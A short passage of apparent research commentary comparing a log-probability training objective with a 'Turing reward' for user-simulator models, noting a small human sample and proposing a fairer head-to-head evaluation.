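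The second study shows that a reduced version of the method did poorly by one judge's criteria. The original result still stands, though its human sample was small. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to train one model with the full log-probability objective and another with the Turing reward, on the same data, and have people judge both. They should also report the log-probability of real replies under each model. The Turing-reward paper plots this only for the model trained to increase it, so it isn't known whether training with the Turing reward made a simulator better or worse at predicting what users say.
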